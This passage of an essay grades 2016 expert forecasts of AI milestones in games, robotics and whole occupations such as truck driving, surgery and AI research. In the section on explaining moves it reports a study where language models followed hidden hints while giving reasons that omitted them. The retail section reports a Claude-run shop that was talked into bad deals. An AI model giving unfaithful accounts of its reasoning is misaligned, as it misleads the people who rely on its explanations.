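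In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues reported that a program called EMPA learned 90 simple games about as fast as people did, often within minutes. But EMPA received a list of the objects on the screen instead of a picture, and the researchers had written all the games in the same language that EMPA used to express its guesses about the rules. That is too much help for EMPA to meet the milestone, even on a generous reading.

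General-purpose models had a better chance of handling any game, but did badly at first. In February 2026, Ying and colleagues tested seven leading models on 100 small games based on popular titles from the Apple and Steam stores. On most of the games, the best models scored less than a tenth of the human average.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, as a test in March 2026. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and their score depends partly on how few actions they take. People can solve all of the games. At release, the best model scored under 1%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

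*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The first score is the fairer comparison with other models, but the survey question is about what a lab could build, so using a lab's own memory features doesn't disqualify the second.

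On a generous reading, AI met the milestone roughly on time in September 2026, a few months after the median answer. On a strict reading, AI hasn't met it, because these games are tiny and wait for the player to move, while a random computer game might be a racing game or a shooter in which a slow player loses. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, can follow instructions in 3D games that it hasn't trained on, but that is less than playing a whole game well. On the strict reading, the milestone is a few months overdue by the median answer but not yet due by the aggregate date of late 2028.

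### Explaining a machine's moves

Levermore and Alexander both counted the explanation milestone as met because of ChatGPT. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, one reader described a chess game in which ChatGPT explained all its moves until it began making impossible ones. The reader thought ChatGPT could also plausibly explain a chess engine's move.

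The main question is whether a plausible explanation is enough. The wording requires an explanation that "feels" complete to a layman, and a layman can't easily tell whether a reason is the real one. A chess engine picks a move because its search found a good position many moves later. ChatGPT could say that the move "controls the centre" without any information about that search. The same problem arises when a language model explains its own choices. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added hints towards a wrong answer to questions, for instance by making "A" the right answer in every example in the prompt. The models often followed the hint and gave reasons that didn't mention it.

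A better explanation uses information from the machine that chose the move. In late 2024 Kim and colleagues extracted the ideas that mattered most in a position, such as a threat to the king, from a strong chess program and had a language model put them into words. Human judges rated the resulting comments as accurate and informative. But this work covered only chess, while the survey milestone covers "any computer game that can be played well by a machine". Some of a machine's ideas may also be hard to put into words. Researchers at Google DeepMind extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters by showing example positions, without explaining the ideas in words.

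On a generous reading, ChatGPT met the milestone in November 2022, about three and a half years early. If the explanation must be true and the method must work for any game, the milestone is a few months overdue. The wording slightly favors the generous reading, because the standard is how the explanation feels. But AI researchers asked in 2016 about explaining "the machine's choice of moves" may well have assumed that the explanation would be correct.

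### Did the labs just stop trying?

An obvious explanation for the overdue games is that nobody was still trying to win them. This is relevant because the survey asked only what labs could do. A lab gets much more publicity for first beating a champion than for winning again under tighter rules. DeepMind moved on to other work after AlphaStar's results in 2019, and OpenAI retired its Dota 2 program that year after beating the world champions. The Angry Birds contest attracted mainly university teams, some made up of students. According to *Atari early*, the contest's website cited the survey's forecast as pressure to do better.

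Another problem with the excuse is that it could be made for any failed forecast. It should count only where the parts of a solution already existed and someone only had to combine them.

StarCraft passes this test, as image recognition was the only missing part. Angry Birds probably does too. Each level gives the player a handful of birds, and a shot is mostly a matter of the angle and the moment to tap the screen. That is far fewer decisions than in Go, where a game has over 200 moves, many with hundreds of options. A rich lab could have built a copy of Angry Birds, let a program practise billions of shots on random levels and had it search through thousands of shots before each real one. A tiny change in angle can make a tower fall differently, so a copy with slightly wrong physics would mislead the program, but human players can't predict the collapse exactly either. A lab could probably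 have done this by 2020, in which case the panel's Angry Birds forecast, its most famous mistake, would count as correct.

Lack of effort is a weaker excuse for the tasks that limit practice. Many research groups have worked on learning Atari games quickly, and by 2021 they had got within a factor of six of the survey's 20-minute limit, measured against stronger players than the survey requires. A lab that aimed for 20 minutes would probably have succeeded by now, though perhaps not by 2021. For Go, nobody has shown how to cut practice by the remaining factor of 80, and a good team might not manage it in a year.

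Scores can rise quickly when the leading labs care about a test. On ARC-AGI-3, the score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. Some of that rise came from general improvement in the models, so it doesn't prove that lack of effort was the only obstacle in other games.

Anyone who accepts the excuse for Angry Birds must also date the successes earlier. If DeepMind could have built Agent57 a year before it did, the panel's forecast for the full set of Atari games was more than seven years too late. The same one-year shift would make poker feasible by the summer of 2018, about a year before the median forecast, so that forecast would still be roughly right.

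## Physical tasks: laundry, LEGO, running and house wiring

A program can practise a computer game millions of times overnight, but a robot learning to fold has to handle a real shirt every time, and someone often has to crumple it again between attempts. The 2016 survey included three physical tasks, and AI Impacts added a fourth in 2023. In February 2023, Levermore graded the first three as unmet and judged that robotics was moving more slowly than the panel had expected. A robot has since met one of the three, within two months of the median forecast.

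| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the median answer | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2, 5.5, 10 | end of 2021 | overdue | overdue |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 5, 10, 15 | mid-2026 | overdue | overdue |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, with a two-legged robot | 5, 10, 20 | mid-2026 | on time (April 2026) | on time (April 2026) |
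| Wire a new house after a one-sentence request | not asked | 2035–2042 (2023 aggregate) | not yet due | not yet due |

According to Asterisk, the 2022 panel moved the forecasts for laundry and LEGO to 2027 and for the running race to 2032. Respondents to the separate 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* had been more optimistic about LEGO than the 2016 panel.

Short labels have changed the meaning of two of these tasks. Alexander's tables in Asterisk overstate the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", when the survey's standard is the median employee of a clothing shop. Levermore's table understates the race as "Beat a human in a 5km race". A robot could meet that description by outrunning an average jogger and still fall far short of the survey's standard.

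### How a robot learns to fold

Most robots that now fold laundry run on a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a network that already handles pictures and text, and add a part that outputs movements. An operator then does the task many times by remote control (teleoperation) while the robot records its camera pictures, its joint positions and the operator's commands. Developers train the network to predict those commands from the pictures and an instruction, much as they would train a language model to predict the next word.

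The set-up in *ALOE* (2026) is typical. The researchers began with 150 demonstrations of a two-armed robot folding a T-shirt. The model receives pictures from cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, and outputs 14 numbers for each step. It plans 50 steps at a time but carries out only five before it gets new pictures, because cloth seldom lands where planned.

Robots that learn by copying people succeed some of the time, but rarely every time. *π*0.6* (2025), from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence, explains why. A robot that grips a sleeve slightly wrong is in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, so its next mistake is likely to be bigger. A language model that writes one answer has this problem to a lesser degree. In a trouser-folding test in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. In four of the six failures,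 it made the first fold but failed at the second.

Physical Intelligence's remedy starts with an operator who watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong, which produces demonstrations of how to recover from the robot's own mistakes. Then the robot practises alone. A second network estimates how many steps remain to finish the job, and the developers label an action good if it brings the end closer than expected and bad if it doesn't. They train the model on both kinds of labelled action, then prompt it to produce only good ones. The company reports that practice more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks.

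### Shirts per minute

In 2010 a robot at Berkeley folded 50 towels without a failure but took about 25 minutes per towel. In 2022, shortly after the forecast date for laundry, another Berkeley group reported a robot that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems, and succeeded 93% of the time. The 2016 panel's date was therefore wrong by a wide margin, even without a comparison between robots and shop staff.

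Reliability has improved greatly since then. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence showed its robot folding 50 different items of clothing it had never handled, in a home new to it, for hours without interruption. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* reports that in April 2026 a rival start-up, Generalist, announced a model called GEN-1 that folded 86 T-shirts in a row. If that run was typical, the failure rate is probably below about 3.5%, but companies naturally show their best runs. The newsletter called the unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar home the more impressive result, which seems right, because shop staff also have to fold whatever arrives. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Generalist conceded some complex tasks fell short of its 99% average.

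Outside the lab, laundry robots still get help from people. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes robots from a company called Weave that fold customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, with remote specialists who step in when a fold goes wrong. *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (RoboHorizon, 2026) reports that the robots worked by themselves 92% of the time, a figure it attributes to Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine. People were therefore in control for almost five minutes of every hour. A shop employee needs no such help, though one remote worker could supervise several robots at that rate, which may make a good business.

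Speed is the larger gap. A person who folds for a living probably takes 10 to 20 seconds over a T-shirt, or three to six a minute. Physical Intelligence's chart of successful folds stops at 70 an hour, so its robot averaged at most a little over one garment a minute. Research groups allow much more time than that before they count an attempt as a failure:

- *χ0* (2026) allows three minutes to flatten and fold one T-shirt.
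- *WARP-RM* (2026) allows four, which includes taking the crumpled shirt out of a bin.
- *ViVa* (2026) allows five, and the robot must also put the folded shirt back in its basket.

These times are limits, not averages, but a five-minute limit suggests that the robots are much slower than a shop assistant. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a large evaluation from November, includes a test that gives a robot 150 seconds to put a T-shirt and a pair of trousers into a washing machine whose lid is already open.

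The milestone is therefore overdue on both readings, and the date by which the median respondent was 90% confident it would be met passed in mid-2026. A grader who ignored speed could accept the 50 garments of November 2025, but the wording requires speed, and even that date would be almost four years late. The 2022 panel's answer of 2027 looks much better. Generalist's robot assembled a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models, so speed on one task can improve greatly in a short time.

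### Pressing bricks together

LEGO bricks hold together because each stud is slightly bigger than the space it goes into, so the plastic bends a little and grips. A robot has to line the brick up to within a fraction of a millimetre, then push hard, with more force for more studs. If the brick is tilted, the push can jam it or snap off part of the model underneath. A piece that overhangs bends away from the push, so it needs a second hand below it. The robot also has to sense the force and give way, because if an arm only follows planned positions, stopping a millimetre too high leaves the brick loose and aiming a millimetre too low can crush the model.

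The number of steps makes this worse. If a robot places each piece correctly with probability p and can't repair its mistakes, the chance that it finishes a set of n pieces is

pⁿ

A robot that places each piece correctly 99% of the time would finish a 300-piece LEGO set about 5% of the time and a 1,000-piece set almost never. At 99.9%, it would finish the 1,000-piece set 37% of the time. Some sets have more than 7,000 pieces. A robot that detects a loose brick and presses it again would do far better than these figures, so checking its own work matters as much as precision.

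Inserting a single piece is no longer the obstacle to assembling LEGO. The note on this task in Grace and colleagues' survey cites a 2016 system that joined single large LEGO pieces. In 2024 Berkeley researchers taught an ordinary robot arm, in an hour or two of practice with human corrections, to push memory sticks into a computer's circuit board with almost no failures. A Carnegie Mellon group designed a small tool that presses a brick on and twists it off, and in 2025 it had two arms build custom models together from ordinary bricks, one supporting what the other pressed. The purpose-made tool seems to conflict with the survey's condition that the hardware be non-specialised. Generalist came closer in September 2025, when it showed robot arms with simple grippers copying small models that a person had just built.

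All of these are small models made of standard bricks. The survey asked about "any LEGO set", which also covers sets with gears, hinges, stickers, pieces a few millimetres wide and a booklet of pictures to follow. Following such booklets was also hard for AI models. In early 2025, the best ones correctly answered about half of the questions in a test of spatial reasoning based on LEGO instructions, while people got more than 90% right. Newer AI models may well have closed that gap.

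Judging by these systems, the milestone is overdue by a few months against the median answer and by about two years against the aggregate date of late 2024. A robot that built one modest set wouldn't meet the milestone, which requires it to be able to build any set.

### The robot half-marathon

Robots ran badly until very recently. In 2021 Cassie, a pair of robot legs from Oregon State University, covered 5 km in about 53 minutes. At the first Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots, in April 2025, many of the 21 entrants fell, some robots' heads came off, and six finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

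A year later more than 100 robots entered, and the winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Associated Press, *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing*, 2026). The winning robot, Lightning, came from Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker. The half-marathon is 21.0975 km, so dividing each finishing time by 4.22 gives the time for 5 km at the same pace.

| Runner | Half-marathon | 5 km at that pace |
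|---|---|---|
| Winning robot, April 2025 | 2:40:42 | 38:05 |
| Human world record, March 2026 | 57:20 | 13:35 |
| Winning robot, April 2026 | 50:26 | 11:57 |
| Remote-controlled robot, April 2026 | 48:19 | 11:27 |

People run 5 km at a faster pace than a half marathon, so the fair comparison is with 5 km specialists. Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia ran 5 km on the road in 12:49 in 2021, and Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda ran 5,000 m on a track in 12:35 in 2020. At its half-marathon pace, Lightning would have beaten Aregawi's time by 52 seconds, and it kept up that pace for about four times the distance.

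According to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), the winner also navigated the course without remote control, and a second Lightning with a remote operator was faster. That robot finished in 48:19, but the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*. Its adjusted time was about 58 minutes, so the autonomous robot won. The survey's wording doesn't mention remote control, but because the survey is about AI, it surely refers to an autonomous robot.

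The survey describes a race against the fastest runners, while this comparison uses times from different days and courses. That difference matters little when the margin is almost a minute over 5 km, so both readings date the milestone to April 2026, about two months before the median answer. The aggregate forecast was 11.8 years (spring 2028), which makes the robot about two years early. If the feat was feasible a year before it was done, it was also about 14 months ahead of the median answer. The 2022 panel had six more years of evidence, but its forecast was roughly six years too late.

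### Why hands lagged behind legs

The 2016 panel expected a robot to fold laundry years before one could win a race, but the race win came first. Four explanations for slow progress in robotics are common: robots have too little training data, touching and gripping things is physically hard, robotics gets less money than language models, and physical tasks often require robots to match a set speed. These explanations overlap, but comparing the milestones helps somewhat to tell them apart.

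The speed requirement explains the least. The LEGO task has no time limit and is still unmet, while the race tests only speed and a robot passed it on time. For laundry, the speed requirement can explain the delay only since late 2025, because before then robots were also too unreliable.

Money explains more, though its effect is hard to isolate. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, the year the panel expected robots to be able to fold laundry. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said a lack of data had held the team back, while other fields had plenty. In this case, the lack of data led to the lack of money. Physical Intelligence was only months old in October 2024 when it showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes, so a determined effort can achieve a lot in a year. But the company built on models trained on pictures and text, and nobody had such models in 2021. So more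 money alone probably wouldn't have made the laundry forecast come true.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of training data. According to The Robot Report, Generalist says its robots succeeded 19% of the time on average when it trained them from scratch on each task, 64% when it started from its earlier general model and 99% when it started from GEN-1. Those models differ in more than the amount of data, and the company did its own testing. The laundromat comparison is cleaner because it used the same model with and without Weave's recordings in its early training. With them, the model missed 42% fewer grasps and needed half as many interventions.

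Running fits this explanation well, because engineers can make the data. They usually train a running robot in a simulator, where thousands of virtual copies fall over and try again at once. They vary friction, weight and motor strength between copies so that what the robot learns still works on a real machine. A foot striking a road is fairly easy to simulate, but a crumpled shirt can take countless shapes, and small errors in simulating friction or stretch change where it ends up. The shortage of data therefore comes partly from the difficulty of simulating contact.

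If a person can do a task by steering a robot's arms remotely, the arms are good enough for it, and the robot's failures come from its control. In *WARP-RM*, the best set of demonstrations consisted of T-shirt folds that operators had finished within 60 seconds. The hardware can therefore fold a shirt in a minute, which is several times faster than the limits in the tests but slower than a shop employee folding by hand. This suggests that control is the main cause of failed folds, and that the arms, or the difficulty of steering them without a sense of touch, explain part of the gap in speed. The operators' slowness also limits imitation as a training method, because a robot that copies slow demonstrations will be slow.

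The hardware does make some tasks impossible. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a robot Olympics of household challenges, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. Physical Intelligence completed the gold task in three categories and the silver in the other two, using under nine hours of new data for most tasks. It says its robot was physically incapable of the other two gold tasks, though a metal tool would have made one possible. The robot was often inconsistent on the tasks it completed.

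### Wiring a house

The wiring task requires both handling objects and moving around. The survey describes a system that must wire a new home without further help, given a one-sentence request and the information an electrician would get about the house. An electrician drills through the frame, pulls cable through the holes, fixes the boxes for sockets and switches, strips and joins the wires, connects the circuits to the main panel and tests them. Cable bends and springs back like cloth, connectors, like LEGO bricks, have to be joined with force and precision, and much of the work is done on a ladder.

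Grace and colleagues rank wiring a house between replicating a machine-learning paper (2035) and writing one (2042), after truck driving and well before surgery. Machines on building sites do much narrower jobs. Since 2020, the toolmaker Hilti has sold a robot that drills holes in ceilings at positions marked in a digital plan, but a worker has to drive it from place to place.

The milestone is not yet due on either reading. The wording sets no speed, so a slow robot would pass. But the robot must get much of the work right the first time, because a loose connection behind a finished wall can start a fire. The success rates that make a good shirt-folding demonstration would be far too low. A house may have several hundred connections, and a robot that made each one correctly 99% of the time would leave a few bad ones in almost every home.

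## Whole occupations: truck driving, retail, surgery and AI research

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked about four whole occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. It has also asked about wiring a new house, a single task that is only part of an electrician's job.

A job counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", as quoted by Grace and colleagues. The organisers told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire also specifies "present-day occupations", so a grader should judge the job as it was when respondents answered, even if companies have since redesigned it around a machine.

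| Occupation | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance (2016) | Date of the median answer | Aggregate date, 2016 | Aggregate date, 2023 | Verdict, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | mid-2026 | 2027 | about 2035 | overdue |
| Retail salesperson | 5, 13.5, 20 | end of 2029 | 2031 | 2033–2035 | not yet due |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | mid-2046 | 2053 | after 2053 | not yet due |
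| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | mid-2066 | 2096–2140 | after the surgeon, before 2116 | not yet due |

### How the four dates moved

The abstract of the 2017 paper gives dates for truck driving, retail and surgery, but not for AI research. A table in Grace and colleagues' supplement gives the AI research forecasts by where respondents had studied, with 80 years for Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. The date for the whole panel should lie between 80 and 124 years, because averaging the groups' curves can't produce a date outside the range of the groups' own dates, although the few respondents who had studied elsewhere could shift it slightly. In the same table, respondents who had studied in Asia expected the retail milestone in 10 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 20.

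The 2023 dates in the table are based partly on the order in which Grace and colleagues rank the milestones. Truck driving falls between two tasks that their preprint lists as 12 years away, so its date is about 2035. Retail comes just before truck driving, whereas in 2016 it came after.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that almost all its questions were the same as in 2016, so the rounds can be compared. The 2022 and 2023 panels both gave later dates than the 2016 panel for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, and earlier ones for AI researcher. A chart in HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) shows that the 2022 panel gave a 90% chance that truck driving could be fully automated within 50 years, and an 80% chance for retail sales. The 2016 medians were 95% and 91.5%. HolonIQ's note on the chart suggests that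 half of surgeons' work may be automated in that time, but the survey asked how likely it was that a machine could do the whole job.

Between 2022 and 2023 all four aggregate dates moved earlier, but by very different amounts. Grace and colleagues compared the two panels' answers to the fixed-probabilities question using trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest answers. An ordinary mean would be useless because the organisers recorded "never" as 100 million years.

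| Occupation | Fall in the trimmed mean, 2022 to 2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 years (no real change) | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years | 8.6 to 35.1 |

The forecast for AI researcher fell a lot, but the interval is wide and the question seems to have been unusually hard. About one in ten people who saw the fixed-probabilities version skipped it, more than for any other question in the 2023 survey. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing or mathematics, the category that includes their own.

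The panel's date for automating the job of AI researcher also conflicts with its other forecasts. In 2023 that date was later than 2047, the panel's date for machines that beat people at every task, including those of AI research. Grace and colleagues can't explain such gaps. In the preprint they suggest that some respondents may have counted a job as automated only once the machines were adopted, despite the instructions, or may have pictured physical work when asked about jobs but not when asked about tasks.

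### Why a job is harder to grade than a task

A job is a bundle of tasks, and because the machine must work unaided, it can't take over the job until it can do the last of them. Suppose a job has seven parts, and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance of being feasible by some date. If the parts are independent, the chance that all seven are feasible is

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Progress on one part of a job usually helps with others, so the parts aren't independent and the true figure would be higher. But a person can be confident about every part of a job and still be right to give the whole job only a 50% chance.

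Rare events cause a second difficulty, because many jobs are mostly routine and a worker's value lies partly in handling the exceptions. Showing that a machine is better at avoiding a rare accident takes a great deal of evidence. If a machine has had no failures in n attempts, the highest failure rate still consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about

3 / n

This matters for both trucks and surgery.

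The third condition, which none of the task milestones has, is that the machine must cost less than human workers. This is easiest to meet where workers are highly paid. Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, while an American retail salesperson typically earns about $17 an hour, so even a very capable shop robot might be too expensive.

### Driverless trucks

In October 2016, a few months after the first survey, a truck from the start-up Otto carried 50,000 cans of beer about 120 miles along a Colorado motorway while its driver sat in the sleeping compartment. Uber, which had bought Otto, gave up on self-driving trucks in 2018. TuSimple drove an 80-mile route in Arizona with nobody on board in December 2021, then left the American market two years later. Waymo halted its truck programme in July 2023, shortly before the third survey. These setbacks may explain why the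 panel changed its forecast between 2016 and 2023.

Regular driverless freight on US public highways began in spring 2025, when Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, started hauling customers' goods between Dallas and Houston. At first the trucks ran by day in good weather. Aurora added night driving that summer and a route from Fort Worth to El Paso in the autumn. By early 2026 it reported about 250,000 driverless miles and no collisions caused by its system. Kodiak, a competitor, has run driverless trucks carrying sand on private roads in the Texas oil fields since about the start of 2025.

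A few weeks after Aurora's launch, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed and said that this observer didn't drive. In February 2026, Aurora planned to run trucks of another make without an observer later that year and to have more than 200 driverless trucks by year's end.

People still do most of the job apart from the motorway driving. Aurora's trucks run between terminals near motorways, where staff inspect and refuel them and attach the trailers. Human drivers often take the loads through city streets to the customer. Remote staff can send a truck guidance in a confusing situation, and a crew has to go out if a truck breaks down. A human driver may also have to check that a load is secure, put chains on the tyres, talk to police and back into a cramped loading bay.

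Even a minor task can be an obstacle to automating truck driving. American rules require a driver who stops on a motorway to set out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Regulators refused in December 2024, Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the regulators granted a temporary waiver. Under the survey's definition, a legal obstacle doesn't make automation infeasible. But the triangles are meant to warn other drivers, so a driverless truck must still do that as well as a person does.

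A driverless truck can keep going all day and night, while American law limits a human driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest. Waymo's robotaxis have driven over 100 million miles without a driver, and the company reports about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas. That is good evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people, but robotaxis are much lighter than trucks and drive at city speeds.

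Aurora's own record is too short to show this for trucks. Large trucks in the United States are in a police-reported crash roughly once every 600,000 miles, so an average human driver would probably also have a clean record over 250,000. Fatal crashes happen about 1.7 times per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a company would need about

3 / (1.7 / 100,000,000) ≈ 176 million miles

without a fatal crash to show that its trucks do better. If 200 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year, about twice what one human driver manages, that would take more than four years.

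Nobody has yet shown that a driverless truck costs less to run than one with a driver. According to the American Transportation Research Institute, a trade research group, running a truck cost about $2.26 a mile in 2024, of which the driver's pay and benefits made up about a dollar. To be cheaper, a driverless system has to cost less than that dollar a mile, including sensors, computers, remote staff and the people at terminals. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year on very little revenue. Most of that is development spending, which a larger fleet would spread over more miles, so the losses don't show that the system will always cost more than a driver.

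The milestone is therefore unmet. It is a few months overdue by the median answer and nearly due by the aggregate date. A generous grader could count long-distance motorway driving as the core of the job, but the cost condition would still be unproven. AI Impacts found that the two forms of the question agreed exactly here, since the half of the panel that answered the fixed-years question also gave a 50% chance within ten years.

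### What it would take for 2027 to be right

On the generous reading, 2027 is still possible. Aurora or a competitor would have to:

- remove the observers and keep them out
- run in rain, fog and high wind as routinely as human drivers do
- publish crash rates over tens of millions of miles that compare well with those of human drivers
- show a full cost per mile below that of a truck with a driver

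The crash data are the hardest to get by the end of 2027, although a grader could accept data on less serious crashes, which take far fewer miles to collect. By the same formula, a few million miles would be enough if the trucks had no crashes.

Under the strict reading, a machine would also have to reach the customer's loading bay on ordinary streets and deal with breakdowns and unusual loads, without terminal staff doing the driver's old work. It would have to fit snow chains at the roadside, which no robot seems close to doing. The 2023 panel's date of about 2035 looks more reasonable for this version of the job.

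### Retail: the till is the easy part

Cashierless shops are the best-known attempt to automate retail. Amazon opened its first Go shop to the public in Seattle in January 2018. Cameras and shelf sensors record what shoppers take, and the system charges their accounts when they leave. In April 2024 Amazon dropped the system from its larger American supermarkets. *The Information* had reported that staff in India reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 purchases in 2022, a figure Amazon disputed. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its Go shops, though it still sells the technology to other businesses, such as stadiums and hospitals.

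These shops are weak evidence about the milestone either way, because American job statistics count cashiers separately from retail salespeople. A salesperson works out what a customer wants, explains the differences between products, persuades the customer to buy, fetches stock, tidies the displays and deals with returns.

Machines can persuade customers to buy. In a 2019 study, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese lender to sales calls from a person or a chatbot. When customers weren't told that the caller was a machine, it sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, sales fell by about 80%. The survey says to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, which probably include customers' dislike of talking to a machine. If that drop is ignored, the chatbot was as good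 as skilled staff on this kind of call, years before modern language models.

AI has since gone further in online selling. In June 2025, AI avatars of the Chinese celebrity Luo Yonghao and his co-host sold about 55 million yuan of goods (around $7.7 million) in one livestream of more than six hours. The avatars relied on Luo's fame and the work of a production team. Amazon says shoppers who use its assistant, Rufus, are 60% more likely to buy something, but people who ask detailed questions about a product were probably closer to buying it anyway.

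Running a shop has proved harder for AI than selling. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model manage a small shop in its San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. A later version of the trial with newer models did much better, though people could still talk the AI into bad deals.

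The physical work remains the largest obstacle. A clothing shop can't fully automate its sales staff until a robot meets the survey's laundry-folding milestone, and even a robot that costs less than $17 an hour must also work fast. The 2016 panel's forecasts were consistent with this, since it expected robots to fold laundry eight years before the full automation of retail sales. It was too optimistic about the folding. Its median date for retail sales is about three years away and will probably also prove too optimistic. Among respondents who studied in Asia, the median date was 2026, which has already arrived.

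### Surgery: eight gallbladders

Most "robotic surgery" involves little automation. With the widely used da Vinci system, a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments. A 2024 review by Lee and colleagues classified 49 surgical robots that American regulators had cleared since 2015 and found that 86% were at the lowest level of autonomy, at which the surgeon stays in control throughout. The most autonomous robots mainly work on bone. Because bone stays still and keeps its shape, a robot can follow a plan made from scans, for example to mill a cavity for an artificial hip. Surgery on soft tissue is harder to automate because the tissue moves, stretches and bleeds.

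Research on robots that operate on soft tissue was already under way when the first panel answered. In May 2016 a team in Washington reported that its STAR robot had stitched pigs' intestines under supervision. In 2022 STAR did the same by keyhole surgery in live pigs, and its stitches were more even than those of surgeons.

In the 2025 gallbladder study, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues trained a da Vinci robot on recordings of people doing one part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the organ to the body. The system, called SRT-H, has two networks. The first uses the video to choose the next instruction in plain words, such as placing the second clip or moving the left arm a little, and the second turns the video and that instruction into movements. Because the first network can issue corrections, the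 robot can recover from a bad grip, which robots trained by imitation alone do badly. It completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders without human help, correcting itself about six times per organ, but it was slower than an expert.

Those organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes out of eight are also too few to show much about safety. The formula above is inaccurate for so few attempts, but an exact calculation shows that the true failure rate could be as high as 31%. When surgeons remove a gallbladder, they injure the main bile duct, a serious complication, in roughly one in 300 operations. A robot would need about 900 operations without such an injury to show that it was at least as safe.

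Besides carrying out the planned operation, a surgeon decides whether the patient needs surgery, explains the risks, changes the plan when the anatomy is unusual, stops unexpected bleeding and looks after the patient afterwards. Language models may well do much of the diagnosis and explanation before robots can deal with the bleeding. Apart from AI research, this milestone is the furthest from a real test, because its median forecast is twenty years away. The record so far fits a late date but doesn't rule out an earlier one. Surgeons now do millions of operations a year with da Vinci robots, and recordings of these operations are the kind of training data that other robots lack.

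### AI research, as the laboratories measure it

Of the four occupations, AI research has the most distant forecast. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent to the fixed-years question in 2016 gave it no chance of being automated within ten years and a 1% chance within twenty. This forecast may still be the first to prove badly wrong, because nearly all of the work happens on a computer and the people who build AI systems know this job better than any other.

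AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much of their AI research their own systems do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads", under human supervision, 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

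OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 38 years earlier than the median forecast in the 2016 survey.

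All of these figures are self-reported, and no outsider has checked them. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, which makes errors in its favour hard to spot. Both companies benefit commercially from appearing to be ahead. Even honest staff can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment by the research group METR, published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but a company's impression of its own work still needs an outside check.

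The measures also don't match the survey's definition. The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who chose the experiment, and an AI that "leads" under supervision isn't working "unaided". In the independent trials of AI-written papers and replications, agents did worst at the work that remains with people, such as deciding which questions matter and noticing when a result is wrong. A company could reach 90% on Anthropic's measure and still need its researchers for that work.

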